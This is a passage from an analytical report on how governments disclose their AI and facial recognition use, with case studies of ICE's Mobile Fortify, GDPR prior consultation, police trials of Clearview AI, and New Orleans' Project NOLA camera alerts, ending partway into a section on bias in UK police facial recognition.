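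The entry gave the first official confirmation that the app used technology from the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* pointed out. It also showed that ICE had started using the app before finishing the safeguards. ICE classed the app as high-impact and marked its testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring and appeal process as still in progress. In the field for potential impacts, ICE wrote that it would identify them during the impact assessment.

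OMB's form has no field for how many people a system affects. The entry did not mention that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, or that agents had used it on American protesters. Bloomberg reported both facts six days later, based on federal records, in *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

### Avoiding the high-impact label

ICE accepted that Mobile Fortify was high-impact. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum safety standards or stop them. OMB presumes that many law enforcement and biometric uses are high-impact, but an agency's officials can overrule the presumption if the AI's output is not "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

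DHS overruled it for 46 of its active uses, nearly as many as the 51 the department classed as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers find people for enforcement. DHS reasoned that the tool only supplies standardised address data. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision at all.

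The 2024 test for higher-risk AI covered systems that control or significantly influence an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses of AI across the 2024 and 2025 lists by agency and name. Of these, 175 kept their higher-risk status and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine that the Department of Justice uses in law enforcement. More than half of the 32 lost the status because agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Some of these changes may be legitimate, but the list gives only the agencies' own reasoning. FedScoop reported that some agencies also removed the higher-risk label around the April deadline.

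The British test of "significant influence" resembles the older American one. British departments have less to gain than American agencies from classifying a tool as out of scope, because the standard requires them to publish a record but not to switch the tool off.

### The two lists compared

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tools in use or on trial that influence decisions about the public or deal with it directly | Most AI uses, including planned and internal ones |
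| Main exclusions | Local government, and arm's-length bodies that do not serve the public | Department of Defense, intelligence agencies, national security systems, most research |
| What agencies may withhold | Details that freedom of information law protects, or the whole record if the tool's existence is secret | Whatever freedom of information law protects, though OMB still receives it |
| Central chasing | The Government Digital Service helps bodies find their tools, and funding depends on a promise to publish | OMB sets yearly deadlines and requires a notice from agencies without AI |
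| Outside audit | A compliance survey by the National Audit Office and an inquiry by MPs | GAO checks entries and, at the IRS, searched for missing systems |

The American list is far longer, but British departments don't have to record internal tools or plans, so the difference is little evidence of which government uses more AI. It also doesn't show that the American list is more complete. There is better evidence of omissions in the United States because GAO looked for them. The National Audit Office asked British bodies whether they complied, which is a much weaker check, and no one appears to have published a search of a British department like the one at the IRS.

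Each country could adopt the best features of the other's system. British departments would be easier to check if they had to report to a central office every year, even when they had nothing to add. American agencies would have a reason to report sooner if funding for a new system depended on an entry.

### What a late list is still good for

Mobile Fortify's entry came too late for anyone outside the government to question the app before agents began scanning faces. But members of Congress who had been relying on a leaked email could now cite the department's own start date for the app and its admission that the safeguards were unfinished. They could also ask in April whether ICE had finished them.

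A late list can also help an auditor decide where to look. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, and an auditor can start with the systems and agencies where it is missing. An auditor can also compare one year's list with the next to find systems that have dropped out or whose risk rating has changed. The comparison is harder when agencies leave out the permanent identification numbers that OMB requires, because a renamed system then looks like a new one.

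Given the exemptions and the omissions that GAO found, a legislator who finds no face recognition under an agency's name in the present lists can't conclude that the agency wasn't using any when it reported. A complete list would allow her to draw that conclusion.

Tracing a reported failure to a particular system requires detailed list entries. NBC News reported that an error in an AI tool for screening résumés had led ICE to send recruits to its offices without training. ICE's list included a résumé-screening tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, but FedScoop could not tell whether it was the tool in NBC's report.

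## Prior consultation with data protection authorities, and the police use of Clearview AI

Under European data protection law, an organisation that plans a risky use of personal data has to consult its data protection authority and wait for advice before it begins. The law covers many AI systems, such as those that score benefit claims or recognise faces, because they handle personal data. But the organisation decides whether its plans are risky enough to need advice, and it can't ask about a system its managers don't know about.

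### The notification duty that the EU abolished

Under the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, organisations generally had to notify a national authority before they began processing personal data by computer. The authority kept a public register of these notices. Governments could exempt low-risk processing. They also had to identify the kinds of processing that posed specific risks, so that the authority could examine such processing before it began.

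The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and dropped the general duty to notify. According to Recital 89, in the GDPR's preamble, notification created administrative and financial burdens but did not always improve the protection of personal data. The EU wanted procedures that focused on processing likely to pose a high risk. Organisations still have to keep records of their processing, but they only have to show them to the authority if it asks.

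Several staff at data protection authorities told the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) that the change had made it harder for them to advise researchers, because they no longer authorise the processing of sensitive data.

### Who decides whether to consult

Articles 35 and 36 of the GDPR set out the new procedure. An organisation first judges whether its plan is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Article 35 gives three examples: automated evaluation that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National authorities publish lists of other kinds of processing that need an assessment, but the organisation has to work out whether they cover its own project.

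If the plan looks risky, the organisation writes an impact assessment. In it, the organisation describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the safeguards it has chosen. An organisation that has a data protection officer to advise it on the law must consult the officer but doesn't have to follow the advice.

The organisation then decides whether the risk would still be high with the safeguards in place, and it must consult the data protection authority only if so. Article 36 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is confusingly worded on this point. It makes the duty depend on whether the risk would be high "in the absence of measures taken by the controller", meaning the organisation responsible. Read literally, this would require consultation for almost any use of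 personal data, since almost any use would be risky without protection.

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, rejects the literal reading. Its guidance for law enforcement bodies, *Vägledning om förhandssamråd enligt brottsdatalagen* (2025), discusses nearly identical words in the EU's directive on police data and says the duty to consult typically arises when a high risk remains and the organisation can't find adequate ways to reduce it. IMY would also like to hear from organisations that are unsure whether they have reduced the risk enough. No leading court decision settles the point. Osiej and Czarnecki's *The requests for prior consultation* (2020) quotes Poland's authority taking a similar view of the GDPR. The authority described the need to consult as exceptional, arising when the available technology and its cost leave the organisation without a solution.

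An organisation that does consult sends the authority its assessment, the purposes and methods of the processing, and the planned safeguards. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can add six weeks for a complex case and pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also use its enforcement powers, which include banning the processing.

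An invented example shows how few systems an authority may hear about. Suppose organisations in a country are planning 100 high-risk systems.

| Step | Who decides | Systems remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations plan high-risk systems | | 100 |
| The organisation recognises the risk and writes an assessment | The organisation | 60 |
| The assessment records a risk that is still high after safeguards | The organisation | 12 |
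| The organisation consults the authority | The organisation | 6 |

The authority hears about six systems:

100 × 60% × 20% × 50% = 6

Organisations broke the law in 46 of the other 94 cases. They didn't assess 40 of the systems, and they didn't consult the authority about six that they had recorded as high-risk. The organisations in the remaining 48 cases may have complied fully. They wrote an assessment and judged their safeguards good enough, so they had no duty to consult. But the authority hasn't seen any of these assessments, so it can't tell which are too optimistic.

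By the organisations' own ratings, 12 systems needed consultation, so coverage is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%. If 16 of the 48 assessments were too optimistic, 28 systems needed consultation and coverage falls to 6 ÷ 28, or 21%. It would be lower still if any of the 40 systems that nobody assessed also needed consultation.

Organisations have a reason to be optimistic when they assess a project's remaining risk. If they record a high risk, they must hand over the project's details, wait up to 14 weeks or longer, and perhaps face a ban, but if they record a moderate one, they can start straight away. This is partly deliberate, since it rewards organisations for adding real safeguards, but it equally rewards safeguards that exist only on paper. South Wales Police had written an assessment of its automated face recognition, and it took a lawsuit to establish that the assessment was inadequate. According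 to Computer Weekly's *Swedish police fined for unlawful use of facial-recognition app*, the court ruled on appeal that the force had failed to assess the risks to people properly.

An authority can punish a failure to consult if it finds out. IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* describes a fine of about €20,000 for a municipality whose school had used face recognition to monitor attendance. Among other faults, the municipality had not done an adequate impact assessment or sought prior consultation.

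### How often organisations consult

The most detailed comparison of prior consultation requests between countries dates from October 2020, nearly two and a half years after the GDPR took effect. GDPR.pl, a Polish data protection website, asked authorities how many requests they had received. Osiej and Czarnecki presented the answers alongside the number of fines that some authorities had imposed.

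| Country | Requests | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | No valid request | 9 |

The survey included only authorities that replied, and it did not record how many requests concerned AI. It also did not count the systems that organisations should have consulted about, so it cannot show what share of those systems they did consult about.

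Osiej and Czarnecki suspected that fear of fines kept organisations from consulting the data protection authority, at least in Poland, where they had seen managers avoid it because contact might harm their business. Germany and Finland fit this explanation, but the United Kingdom does not. It had fewer fines than Finland and about twelve times as many people, yet its organisations made only ten requests for prior consultation. Osiej and Czarnecki accepted that they had too little data to show cause and effect.

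They argued that managers had nothing to fear, because the authority gives a binding opinion that in effect protects the organisation from later trouble. This seems too optimistic, since the GDPR describes the authority's response as advice and nothing in Article 36 grants immunity to an organisation that consults. Such an organisation may well be safer than one that stays silent and gets caught, but it also tells a regulator that can fine it exactly where the problem is.

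Another explanation, from the Polish authority, was that organisations didn't understand the procedure. It turned away the first request, made in October 2018, partly because of a faulty power of attorney and missing information. A few other letters were titled "request for prior consultation" but only sought an opinion on a particular situation. If authorities elsewhere counted letters like these as requests, the national figures aren't comparable.

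Later evidence is less precise but also suggests that requests for prior consultation are rare. Authorities across the EU told FRA in 2022 and 2023 that they received very few. Interviewees thought that organisations did not fully understand the risks of their processing, and found this especially striking when organisations were developing AI systems. Some public bodies had started processing data without consulting the authority because they feared or distrusted it. In December 2025 IMY judged that it was probably receiving relatively few requests from law enforcement, given how fast the technology was developing. Neither FRA nor IMY gave a figure, and no newer survey by country seems to have appeared.

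Authorities hear far more about data breaches, which organisations must report unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Finland's authority received 7,152 breach notices in 2024, according to a Finnish Parliament committee. It had only 90 prior consultations in more than two years. Sweden's authority received 12,276 breach notices in 2025, almost 90% more than the year before, according to the Stockholm lawyer Sofie Axelsson, who cites IMY's annual figures. The Swedish number overstates how many separate breaches occurred, because one failure at a service provider can lead each of its customers to file a notice. Breach notices outnumber consultations partly because the duty to report breaches covers much smaller risks. Organisations probably also find it easier to recognise that they have lost a file than to conclude that their own plan is dangerous.

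In January 2025, IMY called for a review of the GDPR and a stronger focus on risk. The European Commission has since proposed amendments, and IMY's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, described the outcome as still open.

### Two face search tools in the Swedish police

In autumn 2019, the Swedish police consulted the data protection authority about one face recognition tool while some of their staff were trying another without permission.

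The official project used new software to search the police's own register of descriptions and photographs. The police had written an impact assessment and concluded that, with safeguards, the software posed no special risk to privacy. They asked for advice anyway because the technology was new to them. Datainspektionen, the data protection authority since renamed IMY, replied on 23 October in *Förhandssamråd om Polismyndighetens planerade användning av programvara för ansiktsigenkänning mot signalementsregistret* (2019). Its only objection was that the police had not decided how long to keep the strings of numbers that represent each face, and it told them to decide this before starting.

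The unofficial tool was Clearview AI, an American facial recognition service. A user uploads a photograph, and the service compares the face with billions of images the company has copied from websites. It returns likely matches with links to the pages where the images appeared.

IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt brottsdatalagen* (2021) reports that police staff used Clearview AI although nobody in charge had supplied or approved it. Six employees of the national operations department had tried the app, five of them in real police work. They used it to identify victims of suspected child sexual abuse and unknown people in surveillance of organised crime. Staff in the southern police region also used it in child abuse cases and tested it on images from an internal intelligence system.

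Sweden's data protection authority learned from media reports in February 2020 that Swedish agencies might be using Clearview. It knew of none that did, according to IAPP's *Swedish DPA launches investigation into use of Clearview AI*. It planned to send questions to the police, the Coast Guard, the Migration Agency and others. The police replied that spring that some employees had used the app. Staff had stopped using it on 3 March, after the investigation began.

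Swedish police data falls under the Criminal Data Act rather than the GDPR, but the duties are similar. The police must assess any new kind of processing that may pose a special risk to privacy. They must consult the data protection authority, IMY, if a special risk remains after safeguards, or if the type of processing is risky in itself, for instance because it uses new technology. In the second case, they must consult however good they think their safeguards are. IMY reports that most requests now fall into this second category. The duties also apply to trials that use personal data.

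Using Clearview involved biometric data, new technology and a company outside the EU, so IMY readily found that the police should have carried out an impact assessment. It made no finding on the separate duty to consult. Consultation would probably have stopped the trial, since IMY thought police use of a service like Clearview was unlikely ever to meet the law's strict necessity test.

In February 2021 IMY fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000), when the maximum was 10 million kronor. The fine covered the missing assessment, the unlawful use of biometric data and the failure to take measures to ensure that staff followed the law. IMY also ordered the police to train their staff, to inform, where secrecy rules allowed, the people whose images they had uploaded, and to try to have the images deleted. The police could not explain what Clearview had done with the images.

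The police appealed against the fine. They argued that a few of their roughly 33,000 employees had tested a free app without telling their managers, and that the force couldn't assess an app it didn't know about. They also argued that it was unreasonable to expect every employee to do everything right. The administrative court, Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021), upheld the fine and found nothing in the law to excuse the missing assessment. The force had guidelines on phones and personal data, but they contained no specific guidance on face recognition and referred to data protection laws that no longer applied. The police had begun revising their training to tell staff that they must not use outside apps without a prior assessment. The court took this as a sign that the earlier training had been inadequate.

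The court's answer gives police chiefs a reason to find out what their staff are using, but only after the event and only if somebody tells the authority.

### What the Canadian police told the Privacy Commissioner

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national force, had a broader duty to report than the Swedish police did. The federal Treasury Board requires institutions to write an impact assessment for new or substantially changed programmes that use personal information, and to send it to the Privacy Commissioner. They must also notify the Commissioner of any planned initiative that could affect Canadians' privacy, early enough to discuss it. This duty to notify applies whether or not the institution finds that a high risk remains after safeguards.

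The RCMP bought two Clearview licences in October 2019, and its members opened 17 free trial accounts. None of the 19 accounts led to an assessment or a notice, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021). Officers could try new techniques with local approval, and supervisors decided whether an assessment was necessary. The only written reminders to consider one were in the force's information technology manuals. The RCMP had no local or national system for tracking new investigative technology.

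The Commissioner's office became involved after press reports and a complaint from Charlie Angus, a member of Parliament, who worried that police might use Clearview to identify protesters. On 29 January 2020, the office asked the RCMP whether it was using Clearview. The RCMP said it had not used Clearview and promised to assess any face recognition technology before deploying it.

The RCMP's answer was wrong. It later explained that its privacy unit had consulted specialists in its technical investigation branch, none of whom knew that members in five divisions had opened Clearview accounts. The RCMP corrected its answer only after the press reported the February theft of Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP.

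The RCMP's next answer, in May, was also incomplete. The force reported 78 uses: 19 to identify victims, 14 to find suspects who were evading the police, and 45 to test the tool on consenting people, the RCMP members themselves or objects. But Clearview's records showed 521 searches from RCMP accounts. The RCMP explained that one "use" could include several searches, for example with photographs of the same child at different ages.

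The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada thought this possible but did not accept it as an account of the searches. It calculated that 85% were unexplained:

(521 − 78) ÷ 521 = 85%

This calculation treats each use as a single search, so it probably overstates the number of searches unrelated to the reported uses. But the RCMP's explanation would account for all 521 searches only if its members made nearly seven searches per use on average, including the tests. The RCMP had no records showing this, and the Commissioner's office could not confirm that all the searches were for police work.

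The promised impact assessment never appeared. From March to June 2020, the RCMP filled in a checklist to decide whether it needed an assessment. The Commissioner's office had recommended that the RCMP stop using Clearview during the investigation, but the RCMP kept using it for child exploitation cases and emergencies. It stopped in July, when Clearview withdrew from Canada in response to a separate investigation of the company.

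The Commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by collecting information that Clearview itself had gathered unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the Act does not expressly require police to check a supplier's legal position and that such a duty would be unreasonable. It received no fine but still agreed to carry out the Commissioner's recommendations within a year, including a system to track new ways of collecting personal information. The RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner* (2021) called the report "an important step forward" in guiding the police on new technology.

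The RCMP's broader duty to notify therefore produced no more warning than the Swedish one. The Commissioner's office said that timely notice would have allowed an early discussion of the privacy problems, and that proper vetting could have prevented the breach. But the people who dealt with the Commissioner didn't know about Clearview.

### Police chiefs who learned from the press

Finland's National Police Board learned from BuzzFeed News that police had tried Clearview AI, according to EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021). A National Bureau of Investigation unit that works against child sexual abuse had tried the service in early 2020 without the board's approval. The bureau discovered the incident on 8 April 2021 and the board reported it to the data protection authority the next day, according to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI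 reported to Data Protection Ombudsman*. The board filed it as a data breach. The authority issued a reprimand and ordered the board to notify the people affected, where it could identify them, and to ask Clearview to erase their data.

The duty to report breaches could take effect only once the board had learned what its own staff had done. It then led to a report within a day, but this was more than a year after the trial.

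The Australian Federal Police also denied using Clearview while officers were using it. Emails published by The New Daily (2020) show an officer asking in December 2019 whether the information security team had any concerns. A colleague replied that they hadn't "even gone down that path yet" and were running the app on a personal phone. Another officer later joked that someone should tell the media the force was using it.

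Such trials were also common in the United States. BuzzFeed News obtained data listing staff from 1,803 publicly funded agencies as having used or tested Clearview before February 2020. Searching for contracts would have missed any staff who were on free trials.

### The case for fewer notices

The GDPR's design spares authorities a lot of routine paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), they together receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, which already leaves some authorities with too little time for their own investigations. Almost all had gained staff since 2020 but still considered themselves understaffed. Finland's authority took on 13,284 cases in 2024 and ended the year with 60 employees, or about 221 cases per employee. Requiring a notice for every payroll system and customer list would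 add thousands more cases, and hardly any would need close review.

The design also leaves responsibility with the organisation that chooses the system. If an authority had to clear every project, organisations could blame it for any that went wrong. In one small example, the managers of a programme to move British police forces to Microsoft's cloud software told Computer Weekly that the data protection regulator, the ICO, had received their full impact assessment and commented on it in detail. The ICO replied that it had given only informal advice and that nobody had formally submitted the assessment for consultation.

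These are good reasons not to bring back the 1995 rule, but the law can require notice only for named kinds of system, without relying on each organisation's judgement of risk. Quebec makes organisations notify its privacy regulator before they put a biometric database into service, and the regulator can prohibit the database or order changes. Article 36 of the GDPR allows national governments to make organisations consult the data protection authority and get its permission for processing in the public interest. IMY can list types of police processing that always require consultation, although by December 2025 it had not done so. Face recognition would be an obvious entry, and police could then tell from what a tool does whether they had to consult IMY, and could not avoid the duty by rating the tool's risk as low.

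But a list would not have revealed the Swedish trials, because police managers did not know about them. Quebec's rule might also fail to cover an officer who searches someone else's database. Agencies would need to control which outside services staff can use, and check whether those controls work.

Suppliers are another source of information, since they know who has an account. In Canada, Clearview's stolen client list showed that the RCMP had given a false answer, and the company's search records later showed that the RCMP's next answer was incomplete. Regulators could routinely ask companies that sell face search to the police for such records, but they may have trouble enforcing the request against a foreign company. The British regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 for collecting UK residents' images, and the company was still fighting the case in December 2025, when it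 obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

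## Live facial recognition in New Orleans and the city council

The New Orleans police have to report their use of facial recognition to the elected city council every three months. For about two years, officers received live alerts from facial recognition cameras run by a private nonprofit, and the police left these alerts out of their reports. The public learned of the alerts in May 2025 from The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras*.

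### An earlier denial

The council had been taken by surprise before. In November 2020 the city told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in response to a records request, that the police department "does not employ facial recognition software". The department had none of its own, but its detectives were sending photographs to the State Police and the FBI, which ran the searches for them. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* quotes the police superintendent of the time as saying, "I had no idea we even had access to this".

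The council banned the technology that December. An early draft of the ordinance would have required regular reports on every part of the city's surveillance system, but the final version did not. The ban still allowed the city to use evidence from facial recognition if no city official had produced it, asked for it or known that someone was producing it. Eugene Green, a council member, later said investigators could use such information "if it was dropped into their lap", according to Governing's *New Orleans City Council Regulates Facial Recognition*.

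### What the police had to report

On 21 July 2022, with killings rising, the council voted 4–2 to let the police use facial recognition again. According to Insurance Journal (2022), the ordinance listed 39 crimes for which they could use it, including shootings, carjackings and rapes.

Officers could use facial recognition only by sending a still image to the Louisiana Fusion Center, a State Police office in Baton Rouge where law enforcement agencies share information. Examiners there use software to compare the face with a database of photographs, and they return a match only if at least two of them agree. The police could not use facial recognition as a general "surveillance tool" for tracking people in public.

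Two weeks later the council added the reporting duty in a second ordinance, which passed 6–0. According to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022), the police must tell the chair of the council's criminal justice committee how often they sent requests to the Fusion Center, give information about each suspect, and say whether they made an arrest. The sponsors had wanted a judge to approve every search, but the judges objected that they did not understand the technology well enough, which left the council with only the police department's own account.

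The same day, the council ordered the police to supply monthly data on their requests for video from two surveillance hubs, the Fusion Center and the city's Real Time Crime Center. The council did not name Project NOLA, the private network that later sent the alerts. The network was already publicly known. The Lens illustrated its article on the vote with a picture of the control room of Project NOLA, which had 4,000 cameras in the city, according to the caption.

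The quarterly reports made facial recognition seem unimportant in New Orleans. The official channel led to no arrests in its first nine months, according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023). ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* cites a federal audit that counted 19 requests in 2023 and one useful match. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often failed to identify anyone.

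### How the alerts reached officers

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. Businesses and residents host its cameras or connect their own, and the feeds go to a control room on the University of New Orleans campus. By 2025 the network had about 5,000 cameras, about 200 of which could recognise faces. Lagarde told the Washington Post that he began adding the facial recognition cameras in early 2023, after a local woman left the organisation $87,000. The city does not pay Project NOLA and has no contract with it.

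Lagarde built a database of names and faces, partly from police mugshots. Project NOLA said in 2023 that it included more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals". A much shorter "hot list" triggers the alerts. It included about 250 people in December 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Some were wanted by law enforcement agencies, and Lagarde had added others on his own initiative because he believed they were involved in serious crime.

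When a camera matched a passer-by to the list, the software sent the person's name and location to an app that some officers had installed on their phones. The officers quickly looked into the person, went to the location and tried to arrest them. Project NOLA claimed on Facebook that its face recognition cameras had played a part in at least 34 arrests. The Washington Post found that at least four of those arrested faced only nonviolent charges.

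Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the app alerts on 8 April 2025. She told Lagarde by email that they must stay off until she was sure that they met "all the requirements of the law and policies". She said that a captain had spotted the possible problem during a review. Journalists from the Post had been requesting records about the alerts since February, and their requests may have prompted the review, but the published evidence doesn't settle this. Kirkpatrick also said she had not known who made the app. Its maker was Dahua, a Chinese company whose products federal agencies may not buy.

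### Why the alerts were missing from the reports

The council had designed its reporting requirement for searches that the police requested from the state, but an officer could learn of a match in at least three other ways.

| How the officer gets a match | Who runs the search | Who makes the first move | Included in the council reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a still image to the Fusion Center | State examiners | The officer | Yes |
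| Asks Project NOLA to find a suspect | Project NOLA | The officer | No |
| Receives an alert on the phone app | Project NOLA | Project NOLA | No |
| Receives a call, text or email from Project NOLA | Project NOLA | Project NOLA | No |

The last two are the main gap in the ordinance. If the duty covers searches that the police run or request, it doesn't cover results they receive without asking, however often that happens. The 2022 ordinance dealt with the State Police, the supplier that had embarrassed the city in 2020, but left the same gap for the next supplier.

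A request to Project NOLA is harder to exclude, because an officer asks for a search just as he would at the Fusion Center. But the police department decides what counts as a "use" of facial recognition, another case of self-classification. When privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber complained about officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA, the department dismissed the complaints, saying these requests were not a "use". Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, calls this answer ludicrous.

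How complete the reports were depends on who is right about the duty. By May 2025 the police had told the council of one arrest that resulted from a Fusion Center search. On the department's reading, that was the only arrest it had to report:

1 ÷ 1 = 100%

If the duty also covered Project NOLA's matches, the reports included one arrest out of 35:

1 ÷ (1 + 34) = 3%

This is only a rough measure, since the police have to report searches as well as arrests and nobody has verified the 34. Police sergeant David Barnes said Lagarde sometimes overstated the role of his technology. But Lagarde said he posted only a small fraction of his successful matches.

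An auditor would have had trouble finding the missing cases in police files. In most of the arrests for which the department supplied detailed records, officers did not mention facial recognition in their reports. The best public record of the arrests was Project NOLA's Facebook page. The omission from police reports also left defendants unable to challenge matches they did not know about. Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, pointed out that Project NOLA, as a private organisation, has no duty to hand over information about its matches.

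### Whether the police broke the ordinance

Critics say the use of live facial recognition plainly violated the ordinance. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the ordinance allowed searches only in specific cases of violent crime and never allowed live recognition. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana makes a similar point and adds that the law did not allow the police to get live facial recognition from a third party.

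City officials answered that the police had merely received tips. The department said it did not "own, rely on, manage, or condone" the use of Project NOLA's AI by its officers. District Attorney Jason Williams, who had helped draft the 2020 ban as a councilman, compared Lagarde to a "Miss Johnson" who looks out of her window and reports a crime. Kirkpatrick similarly asked at a council committee hearing in July 2025 how an alert differed from a 911 call by someone who had seen a wanted suspect, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*.

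The comparison works for an occasional tip. It is much weaker when officers installed an app to receive alerts, and it fails when the police asked for help. In a 2024 case, a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde still images from city cameras. Lagarde searched for the man's clothing to find better footage, then used facial recognition to suggest a name. The detective found matching photographs on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and a few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him. The police report said Lagarde had helped to identify the man but did not mention facial recognition.

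Barnes said the detective had asked only for videos of the suspect, not his location. Even so, the clothing search raises a separate problem, because when the council relaxed its rules in July 2022, it kept its ban on software that tracks people by characteristics such as clothing (Myers, *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*).

The exception in the 2020 ordinance is also a weak defense for the police. Even if it still applied in 2023, it covered only evidence produced without the city's knowledge or request. The detective had made a request, and officers with the app knew that the cameras were being used to look for people. No court appears to have ruled on these questions.

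### The case for the cameras

Supporters point mainly to the escape of ten inmates from jail in May 2025. Project NOLA's system identified two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alert going out, and officers quickly caught both, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission's *Face Value*. City police were no longer getting the app alerts by then, but state and federal agencies were still receiving matches. Kirkpatrick called this a double standard. Lagarde argued that the pause caused delays and could lead to deaths.

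The escape is good evidence that the system can find a known fugitive quickly, but it does not show how often the cameras pick out the wrong person. Lagarde told Michigan Public that there are hundreds of hits on busy days, but no public log records how many were wrong or what the police did about them. The council can't weigh the benefits against the mistakes without those figures. Council member Lesli Harris asked for a full accounting at the time of the July hearing, and the department maintained that it had no records. Kirkpatrick had announced a formal review of the arrests, the errors and the number of officers involved, but no results seem to have appeared.

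Lagarde says he was open about the technology from the start and that the people who host his cameras hold him to account because they can unplug the cameras. This gives a host, such as a bar owner, some control over his own camera but gives passersby none.

### What the council did afterwards

In 2025 Green and another council member, Oliver Thomas, proposed an ordinance that would have closed much of the reporting gap. It would have covered live facial recognition by the police or a third-party operator and required quarterly reports to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. But it would also have made live facial recognition legal, so the groups most worried about secret surveillance campaigned against it. Agaro wanted the council to restore the 2020 ban instead. Restoring the ban would have forbidden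 most of what Project NOLA did for the police, but the ban did not require regular reports from which the council could have learned of violations.

The council postponed its discussion several times, and Thomas withdrew the proposal on 21 August 2025. His spokesperson told Axios that the proposal needed "further study on impacts" and mentioned a new state law on immigration enforcement (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Opponents feared that federal agents would demand access to any system the city built.

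The council could have required the police to report every facial recognition result they received, whoever ran the search, without deciding whether live recognition should be legal. Officers might not always know how a tipster recognised someone, but they could ask. They would hardly need to ask Project NOLA, since they already knew it used facial recognition.

Meanwhile, officers kept using the network. Emails Wollenweber obtained show them sending photographs to Lagarde as late as November 2025, seven months after the pause. On 5 November Lagarde told a detective that he had "reactivated your account". In December he said he was still sending the police "unsolicited" tips, because he keeps track of who they are looking for. Stanley presumes, plausibly, that the police were still using the system in April 2026, but the emails stop in November.

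No new rule on systems run by others appears to have passed by August 2026. That month the council adopted an ordinance requiring the police department to publish data on its drone deployments and report to the council monthly, according to the New Orleans City Council. This is stricter than the quarterly reporting required for facial recognition, but it covers the department's own drone programme.

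A draft revision of the New Orleans Police Department's manual has the broadest wording so far. The draft, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, would require officers to log every request for facial recognition and every use of it, including through "any outside entity". Each entry would record the names of the officer and the approving supervisor, the crime, and whether there was a match or an arrest. This would cover the detective in the phone case, but it might miss an unsolicited alert, because the draft does not define "use" and the department has already interpreted that word narrowly.

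The city also has some leverage over Project NOLA. Stanley reports that the police let the organisation put cameras on city property. The council could try to make that permission conditional on Project NOLA regularly reporting every match it sends to an officer, and then compare those reports with the police department's own log. Project NOLA could avoid this condition by using only private buildings, where it already has many hosts.

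## Bias in British police facial recognition and the data protection regulator

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, knew that police forces used facial recognition to search a national database of custody photographs. It was in regular contact with police bodies and the Home Office, the interior ministry that supplies the software. But it learned only in late November 2025 that the software returned wrong matches far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. About 20 months earlier, the Home Office had seen draft results showing a possible bias.

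### How the search works

The Police National Database combines records from all 43 police forces in England and Wales and from other agencies, such as Police Scotland. Since 2013 it has offered retrospective facial recognition, which police use after an event to identify someone in a still image from a source such as a street camera, phone or doorbell. Software compares the image with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In all of 2021 they ran fewer than 20,000, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.

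The software scores how closely each custody photograph resembles the submitted image and returns those that score above a set threshold. A trained operator compares the faces by eye and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also more people who merely look like them.

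### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software, which is made by the German company Cognitec. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

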